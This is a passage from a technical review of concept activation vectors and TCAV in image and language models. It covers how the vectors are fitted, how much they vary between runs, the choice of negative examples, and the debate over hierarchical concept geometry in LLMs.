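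*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes the difference in general terms. That paper (2026) defines the pattern as the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept, and the filter as the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation. Multiplying the pattern by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix gives the filter's direction. If the noise in the example has variance 1, the covariance matrix is

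Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], with inverse Σ<sup>−1</sup> = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

and multiplying Σ<sup>−1</sup> by (1, 0) gives (1, −1).

The classifier's vector is better for deciding whether a new picture shows stripes. Pahde and colleagues accept this, and suggest that classifiers may be the better choice for models that predict from concept scores. But TCAV estimates how a logit would change if the concept changed, and the difference of means is the natural choice for that.

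The two methods agree when the activations within each set vary equally in all directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if the activations also follow a normal distribution, FastCAV matches Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. They extend the argument to SVMs in activation spaces with very many dimensions, where most pictures help determine the boundary. In the last block of ResNet-50, 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones helped determine it.

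Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the two kinds of vector, it averaged 0.8 to 0.9 over concepts and layers, depending on the network. A similarity of 0.85 means an angle of about 32 degrees, which can change the sign of a sensitivity when the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the concept. But when Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two methods on ladybird pictures, both ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged".

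Changing the units of the activations can also make the vectors point in different directions. If a researcher multiplies the first number in every activation by 1,000, the first entry of the difference of means grows by the same factor. Pahde and colleagues prove that the corresponding weight in ordinary logistic regression shrinks by that factor. If both vectors started as (1, 1), they would become (1000, 1) and (0.001, 1), which are almost at a right angle. The corresponding entry of the gradient also shrinks by a factor of 1,000. This cancels the change in the difference of means, so every sensitivity keeps its sign, but it compounds the change in the logistic regression weight, so some sensitivities can change sign.

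### Experiments with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues tested which vectors were closer to the true direction by making images in which they controlled the concept. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single feature such as a particular yellow beak. For each test picture, they made one version with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction.

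The difference of means was closer to this direction than the SVM's vector at all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. This test somewhat favours the difference of means, because averaging many such pairs produces a difference of means. But it also measures how an activation changes when the concept appears, which is what a TCAV user wants to know.

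The birds made it possible to test TCAV itself. Everything except the defining feature varied at random, so a network had to use that feature to classify the birds, and a correct TCAV score should be far from 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers' vectors gave scores closer to it. On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. Most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on unseen pictures, so checking only their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

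Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to repair models that had learned to rely on the timestamp or the brightness. They trained each model further with a penalty equal to the square of its sensitivity to the unwanted concept. If the vector does not point in the direction of that concept, the penalty applies to the model's sensitivity to something else. The table gives the accuracy of the repaired models when every test picture contained the misleading feature.

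| Network | Feature | No repair | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 63% | 75% |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
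| Vision Transformer | Brightness | 38% | 48% | 62% | 61% |
| Vision Transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

The difference of means had a large advantage for the timestamp on VGG16. Elsewhere the gap was often small, and on the Vision Transformer logistic regression did about as well. Repairs with the difference of means never lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than two percentage points. The choice of vector made little difference to accuracy for sticking plasters, which appear in some of the original skin photographs. On ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, the plasters had barely affected accuracy before any repair.

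### The original validation

The original evidence for TCAV came from simpler tests that Kim and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018. The first used the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from the heatmap study. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption, and used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. For each class, they then fitted one CAV for the pictures and another for the captions, using images in which they had shuffled all the other pixels.

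For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the picture concept had the higher TCAV scores. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture concept's score rose too. The scores therefore matched the known answer. The test was fairly easy, though, because a printed word and a cucumber have so little in common that even a rough direction could separate them.

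The 50 people in the heatmap study saw heatmaps from two of these networks and read them correctly only 52% of the time. The study compared two kinds of heatmap, and whenever one kind conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Because participants saw only heatmaps, the study shows a weakness of heatmaps but does not show that people interpret TCAV scores correctly.

The third test had no known answer. A model graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 scored relatively high. This fits the model's errors, because it often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight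 for grade 1. Nobody made that change, so it is unknown whether the aneurysms caused the errors.

### Concept vectors in language models

Researchers who study language models often build concept vectors from prompts by the same subtraction. They run the model on prompts that bring up a concept and on comparison prompts that don't, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract the comparison average from the concept average. They can then steer the model by adding the vector to its activations while it generates text. TCAV calculates the effect of a tiny step along the vector, whereas steering takes a large step and lets researchers observe the output.

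*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) steers models with one vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "bread", "justice" and "orchids", using a method Lindsey published in 2025. The researchers added a vector partway through Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected 242 of the concepts in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gave a direction associated with detection.

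To test this direction, the researchers took the vectors of concepts that the model readily detected and replaced the component along the direction with the matching component from a concept that the model rarely detected. The detection rate fell from 66% to 39%. When they kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector, the rate fell to 44%. The direction found by the difference of means therefore affects the model's answers, but the rest of the vector matters almost as much.

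A language model also produces a separate activation for each token, which is a word or part of a word, so a researcher has to decide which tokens' activations to use. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by the dot product of its activation and a concept vector. Many of their vectors came from linear classifiers, which researchers still use alongside subtraction. They also applied the method to images, where a token is a small patch. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens without it.

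The highest-scoring tokens were much more reliable than the rest. Goldberg and colleagues used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct to detect emotions in text and measured the results by F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. Using only the highest-scoring tokens gave an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for averaging over all the tokens and 0.21 for using only the last one.

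## How much a concept vector and its score vary between runs

Two people can test the same concept on the same layer of the same network and get different vectors, because each draws the negative examples at random. Averaging the scores of many runs, as Kim and colleagues did, reduces the variation, but a tester with a limited number of examples must choose between splitting them across many runs and using them all to estimate one vector well.

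Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured this variation in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. One of their test cases is a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data come from UCI Adult, a dataset of US census records. Rows marked "Female" in the sex column form the concept set, and rows drawn from the whole dataset form the negative set.

### How quickly the vector settles

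Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variances of the vector's *d* entries across runs, a sum known as the trace of the covariance matrix:

Var(*v*) = Var(*v*<sub>1</sub>) + Var(*v*<sub>2</sub>) + … + Var(*v*<sub>d</sub>)

The sum is zero only if every run gives the same vector. For a difference of means, it is easy to calculate. The average of the concept set stays the same, so only the average of the *N* random activations varies. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations, then

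Var(*v*) = tr(Σ) / *N*

and ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance.

For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance falls at the same rate once *N* is large, though a stable vector can still represent the wrong concept. The theorem assumes that the random examples are independent draws and that they surround the concept set's average activation, so that a share of them lies beyond it in every direction. It also assumes that extreme activations are rare, that the fitted weights approach a fixed vector as *N* grows, and that the classifier's constant falls at a matching rate as random examples outnumber concept examples. A further technical condition rules out rare runs with huge errors.

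To test the prediction, they varied *N* from 10 to 300 and fitted 50 vectors at each value. Besides the census data, they used texture concepts in image classifiers, groups of adjectives in language models that processed film reviews, and textures in the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/*N* in all these settings. They also fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the variance that more random examples don't remove. According to the theorem, *b* should be zero. The last two columns below show these curves' values at the smallest and largest *N*.

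| Concept and layer | Method | Fitted variance | *N* = 10 | *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Female", input layer | SVM | 1.41/*N* + 0.606 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| "Female", input layer | Difference of means | 6.05/*N* + 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Textures, ResNet-50 | SVM | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Textures, ResNet-50 | Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Textures, ResNet-50 | Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

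The difference of means follows the prediction closely, but the SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, does not. One possible reason is that the software's training procedure for the SVM is random, which the theory leaves out. For vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity between two runs is 1 minus the variance, so a variance of 0.61 would mean an average similarity of only 0.39.

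The vectors for "male" varied more than those for "female", possibly because about two thirds of the people in UCI Adult are men. A random negative set has about the same proportion of men, so subtracting its average from the women's average leaves about two thirds of the difference between the sexes, while subtracting it from the men's average leaves about one third. The same amount of noise is therefore about twice as large relative to the length of the "male" vector.

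### Why the score can keep changing

The variance of each sensitivity also falls as 1/*N*, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline inputs. The score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, and the sensitivity of a borderline input is so close to zero that a slight change in the vector reverses its sign.

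Suppose that 60 of 100 people have clearly positive sensitivities to "female", 20 have clearly negative ones and 20 are borderline. If the borderline people have similar gradients, their sensitivities change sign together between runs, and the score is either 0.6 or 0.8. If both values are equally likely, the score's variance is 0.01. If the 20 signs changed independently, most of the changes would cancel out and the variance would be 0.0005. Adding more people to the test doesn't reduce the variance if their signs also change together.

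For the census model, the fitted curves give the following score variances. The SVM rows are for "female", while the paper gives only one difference-of-means curve per layer. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

| Layer | Method | Variance, *N* = 10 | Variance, *N* = 300 | Standard deviation, *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | SVM | 0.129 | 0.073 | 0.27 |
| Input | Difference of means | 0.127 | 0.024 | 0.16 |
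| First hidden | SVM | 0.206 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| First hidden | Difference of means | 0.181 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

With a standard deviation of 0.24, a single score of 0.7 for "female" is hard to distinguish from 0.5, the value for no effect. Scores for the textures varied much less, with a standard deviation that levelled off at about 0.06 on ResNet-50 with an SVM.

Borderline inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the SVM's vectors were still varying at *N* = 300. Using the difference of means instead made the vector stable, and the score's variance in the first hidden layer fell almost to zero. In principle, the variance levels off permanently only if some inputs have exactly zero sensitivity to the vector that the fit approaches. The sign of any other input's sensitivity eventually settles, although this may take far more than 300 examples.

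### Averaging several runs

Averaging the scores from *s* independent runs with equal variance divides the variance by *s*. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random examples among different numbers of runs and found that the average score was more stable with more runs. Doubling the number of runs multiplied the computing time by about 1.5. They therefore recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score. For a stable vector, they recommend computing it as a difference of means, with as many random examples per run as possible.

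The fitted curves show when splitting the examples pays off. One run with all *R* examples has a score variance of *a*/*R* + *b*. With *s* runs of *R*/*s* examples each, the variance of the average is

(*as*/*R* + *b*) / *s* = *a*/*R* + *b*/*s*

Splitting therefore reduces only *b*, the part of the variance that adding examples doesn't remove. In the census model's first hidden layer, one SVM run with 300 examples has a score variance of 0.058, and ten runs with 30 examples each reduce it to 0.010. With the difference of means, *b* is close to zero, so splitting leaves the variance at about 0.006.

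### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose changing the score instead. The ordinary score counts an input with a sensitivity of 0.01 as 1 and an input with −0.01 as 0. α-TCAV replaces these counts with

Φ(*αS*)

where *S* is the sensitivity, *α* sets the steepness of the curve, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. At *α* = 1, the two inputs count as about 0.504 and 0.496, so a change of sign hardly affects the score. As *α* increases, the counts approach 1 and 0 again. An input with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as 0.5. Under the ordinary score it counts as 0, so a concept with no effect on any input gets the same score as one that lowers every logit.

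The right *α* depends on the size of the sensitivities. If every zebra picture had a sensitivity of 0.01, the ordinary score would be 1, but the smooth score at *α* = 1 would be only 0.504. Typical sensitivities in ResNet-50 were around 0.001 in one layer and 0.01 in a later one, so Schnoor and colleagues first divided them by their root mean square. This makes *α* comparable between layers, but it also removes the overall size of the effect, so the rescaled score still can't distinguish a uniformly weak effect from a uniformly strong one.

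Schnoor and colleagues propose two values of *α*. They model the sensitivity of a single input as normally distributed across runs, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*N*. Here *μ* is the sensitivity that would remain with unlimited examples, and *σ* measures the noise from sampling. The first value,

*α*\* = (1/*σ*) √(*N*/(*s* − 1))

gives the same average score as splitting the *N* examples into *s* runs, but needs only one vector. The second,

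*α*<sup>†</sup> = √*N* / *σ*

turns the score into the probability that *μ* is positive, for someone who began with no preference among its possible values. An observed sensitivity one standard error above zero gives Φ(1), or about 0.84.

The first version of the paper used a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as Φ once rescaled. Schnoor and colleagues tested ResNet-50 using texture concepts, a difference of means and 1,000 examples, and repeated each test 50 times. With *α* fixed at 1, the variance was 8% to 13% of the variance of averaged runs, but the scores moved towards 0.5. With *α* = 3, the scores stayed close to the averaged ones, but the variance fell less. The first proposed value, *α*\*, had a lower variance than averaging for every concept and number of runs, while *α*<sup>†</sup> gave scores that were further from 0.5 but varied more. Computing one smooth score took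 about 2 seconds, and 50 averaged runs took 11 seconds.

In another test, the ordinary score's variance stayed flat as the total number of examples grew, while the smooth scores' variance fell. The comparison was uneven because the ordinary score's vector always used 50 examples, while the smooth scores' vector used all of them. In later tests on photographs of birds, every method's variance fell with more examples, although the ordinary score still varied most.

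### Many runs or one vector

Wenkmann and Garreau would spread a fixed number of examples over several runs and average the results, while Schnoor and colleagues would use them all for one vector. The table compares the two approaches under the normal model for a single input, with 300 examples used either all at once or in ten runs of 30. The concept has a small positive effect (*μ* = 0.1*σ*) in the first two columns of results and no effect in the last.

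| Method | Average score, small effect | Variance, small effect | Variance, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, ordinary score | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| Ten vectors, averaged | 0.71 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| One vector, *α*\* | 0.71 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| One vector, *α*<sup>†</sup> | 0.89 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

Averaging makes the score more stable but also lowers it from 0.96 to 0.71, because vectors fitted to 30 examples more often give the wrong sign. Scores from runs of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. *α*\* reproduces the average of 0.71 with less variance. When the concept has no effect, the variance falls by about a third, less than the 45% to 55% that an approximation in the first version of the paper suggested.

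If the concept has no effect on an input, the probabilities that *α*<sup>†</sup> gives for that input are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one run in ten gives a value above 0.9. Adding examples doesn't change this, because *α*<sup>†</sup> grows as the noise shrinks, but with a fixed *α* the variance falls as *N* grows.

These guarantees assume normally distributed vectors with a known covariance. In the texture experiments, Schnoor and colleagues estimated *σ* from the spread of sensitivities across pictures. But sensitivities also differ between pictures for reasons unrelated to the random negative set, so the resulting score is not a reliable probability. The revised version instead uses the covariance of the vectors to set a separate scale for each input.

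With a difference of means, an analyst can estimate that scale from a single run by taking the dot product of the input's gradient with each random example's activation, then dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*N*. Suppose a person in the census data has an estimated sensitivity of 0.02 to "female", and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 100 random examples, the standard error is 0.02, so if the true sensitivity is also 0.02, about 16% of runs will give it the wrong sign. With 400 examples, about 2% will.

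These standard errors show which inputs are borderline, so they are worth reporting whichever score the analyst chooses. If few inputs are borderline and the vector is stable, one run with all the examples is enough. If many are borderline, averaging or a smooth score will make the result vary less, but the analyst should also report that the model's response to the concept is close to zero for those inputs.

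A report of an averaged score should give the fitting method, the number of runs, the number of random examples in each run, the standard deviation of the individual scores, and a baseline. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which gives recommendations for using CAVs, gets its baseline from vectors fitted to pairs of random sets. It then compares the concept's average score with the random average using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different variances, with a significance threshold of 0.01. The random average is often close to 0.5, but it is safer to measure it than to assume that value.

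An analyst who plans to reuse the vector, for example to remove information about sex from the activations, should also report the vector's variance, because averaging scores does not stabilise the vector. In further tests by Wenkmann and Garreau, larger concept sets also made the vector more stable, so repeated runs with the same women in the concept set understate how much it could vary.

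## Yes-or-no concepts and concepts with several categories

A large negative set makes a CAV stable, but the vector still depends on what the negative set contains. "Not striped" can mean random pictures, pictures known to have no stripes, or pictures of another texture such as dots. Each choice generally gives a different direction. The same problem arises when a concept has several categories, as religion and race do, because "not in this category" covers several groups.

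### What the negative examples contain

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 0) for striped pictures, (0, 3) for dotted ones and (0, 0) for plain ones. The table shows the difference of means for "striped" against three negative sets. The last two columns give the sensitivity along each vector, after scaling it to length one, for two possible gradients of a class logit.

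| Negative set | Difference of means | Sensitivity, gradient (0, −1) | Sensitivity, gradient (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (3, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dotted | (3, −3) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Half dotted, half plain | (3, −1.5) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the gradient (0, −1), dots lower the logit and stripes have no effect on it. Two of the three "striped" vectors still give a positive sensitivity, because moving along them also means moving away from dots. With the gradient (1, 1), stripes and dots raise the logit equally, so the vector that contrasts them gives a sensitivity of zero even though the logit depends on stripes.

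If the negative set is random, some of its pictures will be striped too. Provided that those pictures resemble the concept set, they shorten a difference of means but don't change its direction, as with the women among the random rows of the census data. The other random pictures matter more, because what they show determines the direction.

A relative CAV uses examples of another chosen concept as the negative set. Kim and colleagues introduced it because related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have similar vectors when each is contrasted with random pictures. Training a classifier on brown hair against black hair gives a single line, and a picture's position along it measures which of the two it resembles more. A picture of blond hair also has a position on this line, although it shows neither color. For three textures, Kim and colleagues contrasted each one with the other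 two pooled. They used such vectors for the zebra test, so its result concerns stripes relative to other textures.

### Skin lesions with and without a feature

*Explaining Explainability* used a medical model to test how much the negative set matters. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, then built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and visible blood vessels. In their data, experts had labelled each feature as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. Each concept set had 70 images. For comparison, they also built CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which should not affect a diagnosis.

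With random lesions as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate on unseen images, compared with about 50% for guessing. With images labelled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. The classifiers for the ruler and the dark edges were 80% to 90% accurate.

Accuracy with random negatives may be low partly because some of the negatives contain the concept. If 40% of the random lesions had regular blood vessels, even a perfect detector of regular blood vessels would score only 80% on sets of equal size, because it would detect them in pictures labelled as lacking them. Using "absent" images removes this source of error, but accuracy was still modest, which suggests that the model encodes these features weakly or that a linear classifier cannot find them with so few images.

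The researchers suspect that using a shared set of "absent" images as negatives caused a different problem. Regular and irregular blood vessels are opposites, so the researchers expected the two vectors to be dissimilar. Instead, the vector for regular vessels was most similar to the one for irregular vessels, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, compared with zero or less for every other concept. Other pairs of opposites showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random negatives.

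Geometry supports this suspicion. If the averages for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" were equally far apart, the two differences from "absent" would form an angle of 60 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Both vectors would contain the change from no visible vessels to some. A similarity above zero is therefore compatible with a model that separates all three categories perfectly. It also means that neither vector isolates regularity. A relative CAV of regular against irregular vessels would remove the shared part.

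The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. There was little sign of this in the scores themselves, which were consistent across layers for many of the concepts and similar with both negative sets. The irregular features also scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The test followed an earlier study of skin cancer by Yan and colleagues, and *Explaining Explainability* notes that it is unclear which negative sets that study used.

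### Three or more categories

The blood vessels already have three categories. One-hot coding, the usual way to record such a label, gives each category an entry that is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. With three religious groups, the labels are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The entries always add up to 1, so the last follows from the others, and *k* categories contain only *k* − 1 independent distinctions. Numbering the groups 1, 2 and 3 instead would impose an order and equal spacing, which makes sense only for a concept measured on a scale.

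A researcher can turn these labels into vectors in several ways. One-vs-rest coding contrasts each group with everyone else and gives *k* vectors. Pairwise coding contrasts every two groups and gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2, or ten vectors for five groups. A third method measures each group from a common centre. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, use it to build a bias subspace, which is a set of directions for the groups of one protected attribute. They collect a few words or phrases for each group, average their embeddings to get a group mean *m*<sub>i</sub>, and subtract the average of the group means:

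*a*<sub>i</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*, where *μ* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *m*<sub>k</sub>) / *k*

Suppose the averages from the texture example belong instead to three religious groups, with means (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). Subtracting their average, (1, 1), gives the offsets (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). The offsets add up to zero, so each can be calculated from the others. For *k* groups, the offsets therefore span at most *k* − 1 dimensions, which is also the number of independent distinctions in the labels.

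One-vs-rest vectors depend on who makes up the rest. If *s*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the rest that belongs to group *j*, the difference of means for group 1 is

*m*<sub>1</sub> − Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>*m*<sub>j</sub> = Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>j</sub>)

which is an average of the pairwise contrasts, weighted by group size. When the other groups are equally common, this is parallel to the group's offset. When one group dominates, the vector turns towards the contrast with that group.

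| What group 1 is contrasted with | Vector | Angle from group 1's offset |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 2 and 3 in equal numbers | (3, −1.5) | 0° |
| 90% group 2, 10% group 3 | (3, −2.7) | 15° |
| Group 2 only | (3, −3) | 18° |
| Group 3 only | (3, 0) | 27° |

A vector labelled "group 1" can thus be almost the same as one for "group 1 rather than group 2", and this can reverse the result of a test. If the gradient of a logit were (0.7, 1) for every input, the sensitivity would be positive along (3, −1.5), the vector from the evenly mixed negative set, and negative along (3, −2.7), the vector from the lopsided one. The TCAV score would then be 1 with the first set and 0 with the second, although the model and the examples of group 1 are the same.

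The makeup of the rest is therefore part of what the concept means, and an auditor should report it alongside the concept set. To stop the largest group from dominating, the auditor can draw equal numbers of examples from each group or average the group means. But the pairwise contrast measures more directly how a model treats a minority compared with the majority.

Averaging the group means removes the effect of group size, but the centre still depends on which groups are included. Adding a fourth group with mean (3, 3) to the example moves the centre to (1.5, 1.5) and changes group 1's offset from (2, −1) to (1.5, −1.5). Schröder and colleagues chose binary gender and ethnic groups from an American perspective. They note that adding non-binary gender would be easy, although it might have made their methods harder to compare.

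With only two groups, the two offsets are opposites. A text that mentions both men and women scores zero relative to the centre on both offsets if its embedding lies halfway between the group means, and a text that mentions neither may also score zero. Schröder and colleagues report that such texts caused problems for their gender directions. One-hot labels also don't suit texts that mention both, because more than one category applies. Some datasets avoid this by giving every group a separate yes-or-no label.

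Since offsets add up to zero, they also tend to point away from one another. The offsets of three equally spaced groups have pairwise cosine similarities of −0.5. *Explaining Explainability* found negative similarities between colour vectors in a network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The paper attributes this to the network encoding that a shape has only one colour. The negative sets may explain part of it, because random pictures from this dataset contain many blue and green shapes.

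### Categories and hierarchies in language models

A religion has no single opposite, and neither does "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, build a theory of such concepts on the last step of a language model. At that step, the model gives each token *y* in its vocabulary a logit *a* · *g*(*y*), where *a* is the last layer's activation and *g*(*y*) is the token's unembedding vector, a list of weights like those of a class in an image classifier. Adding a vector *v* to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by

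*v* · (*g*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) − *g*(*y*<sub>0</sub>))

whatever the preceding text was.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of yes-or-no concept. A binary contrast, such as male versus female, compares two named values. Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" can define it, and its representation is a direction with no particular length. A binary feature, such as being an animal, compares one value with everything else. Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" raises the probability of animal words without changing the relative odds of any two animals. A vector that also made "dog" more likely relative to "robin" would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

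This requirement fixes the vector's length as well as its direction. Because the odds between any two animal words must stay the same, every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector. All the other words must also share a single dot product, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. The animal words' dot product then gives the vector a natural length, so it makes sense to add and subtract such vectors.

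A small example shows what follows. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "robin" and (0, 0) for "car". The vectors for the features are then

mammal = (1, 0), bird = (0, 1), animal = (0.5, 0.5)

Adding the animal vector to an activation raises the logits of "dog" and "robin" by 0.5 each and does not change the logit of "car". The difference between the mammal and animal vectors is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, the vector for a narrower concept equals the vector for the broader one plus a part perpendicular to it. Similarly, the contrast between plants and animals is perpendicular to the contrast between mammals and birds.

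For a concept with several categories, each category's vector is a corner of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the model can give the categories any mix of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The three corners can't lie on one line, because then no step along the line could raise the probability of one category without changing the odds between the other two. A simplex with *k* corners has *k* − 1 dimensions, the same number as the group offsets.

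Right angles depend on how one measures them. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembedding vectors, which means centring them on the vocabulary's average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions:

*g*(*y*) = Cov(*γ*)<sup>−1/2</sup>(*γ*(*y*) − mean(*γ*))

where *γ*(*y*) is the token's original vector. With a matching change to the activations, this leaves the model's probabilities as they were. Without the rescaling, the right angles do not appear in the model Gemma-2B.

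Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, using Gemma-2B and, for the nouns, LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words had roughly the predicted dot product with that vector, while random words had a dot product close to zero. In another test, they added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to the activations. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06. The reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so those odds were nearly unchanged only on average. This test used vectors fitted to all the available words, including the ones it tested.

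### Nonsense categories

Nothing in the example of the dog and the robin depends on their being animals. Any two tokens with vectors at right angles would give the same result under any made-up category name. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues build their objection on this point in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and *a* alone is a "lant". If the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can put all the token vectors at right angles, and the predicted relationships then hold for bleggs and lants too. (They add up the letters' vectors, which breaks the first relationship. Averaging the vectors, as in the example above, restores it.)

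Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues also argue that almost any small set of vectors in such a space forms the corners of a polytope. In their experiments, categories made of random words formed simplices and showed the same right angles. So did animal categories when a random, untrained matrix replaced the unembedding vectors.

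The critique also tested emotions and found that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Kiho Park replied, in a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that the plot had not used a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the same words, its cosine similarity with the sadness vector was 0.22.

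A slightly positive value fits the choice of negative set. Centring on the whole vocabulary contrasts joy and sadness with words in general, so both vectors can share whatever distinguishes emotion words from other words. Contrasting joy with other emotions would be more likely to give a vector that points away from sadness. The critics still worry about steering, because moving away from sadness need not mean moving towards joy. A vector that contrasts joy with sadness is better for steering.

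Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added two. The first replaced each concept's parent in the hierarchy with a random concept. The difference between a concept and this false parent was far from perpendicular to the false parent, as expected. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and if two vectors *u* and *r* are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between *u* − *r* and *r* is −0.71. This near-perpendicularity therefore can't explain the result for true parents.

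The second baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "mammal" became a random set of words inside a larger random set called "animal". The right angles remained because, as in the blegg example, they follow from one set lying inside the other. With plain averages, this is partly arithmetic. If the child sets together make up the parent set, their offsets from the parent's average, weighted by set size, add up to zero, and so do the weighted dot products of those offsets with the parent's average. Park and colleagues' estimator is more complicated than an average, but they describe the two as similar.

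To break the nesting, they drew a separate 70% of the words for each concept. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones fell to a cosine similarity of around −0.2. Random vectors should give roughly this value, since averaging predicts −0.19 for a parent with three times as many words as the child. The real vectors stay nearly perpendicular because animal words resemble one another, so two different samples of them have nearly the same average. The test is therefore good evidence that the words in a real category share a common part, which random categories lack. It is weaker evidence for the right angles themselves, since nesting produces them even in shuffled data.

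The simplices are harder to defend as a finding, because random categories form them too. Park replied that the theory also predicts that each category's words will gather at its corner. In the real data, the words were somewhat dispersed around the corners. One commenter on the earlier critique also got simplices from random tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, so the size of a simplex may be more informative than its existence.

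### An explanation from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real and give a simpler reason for it. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy occur near each other in text more often than distant ones. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the curve

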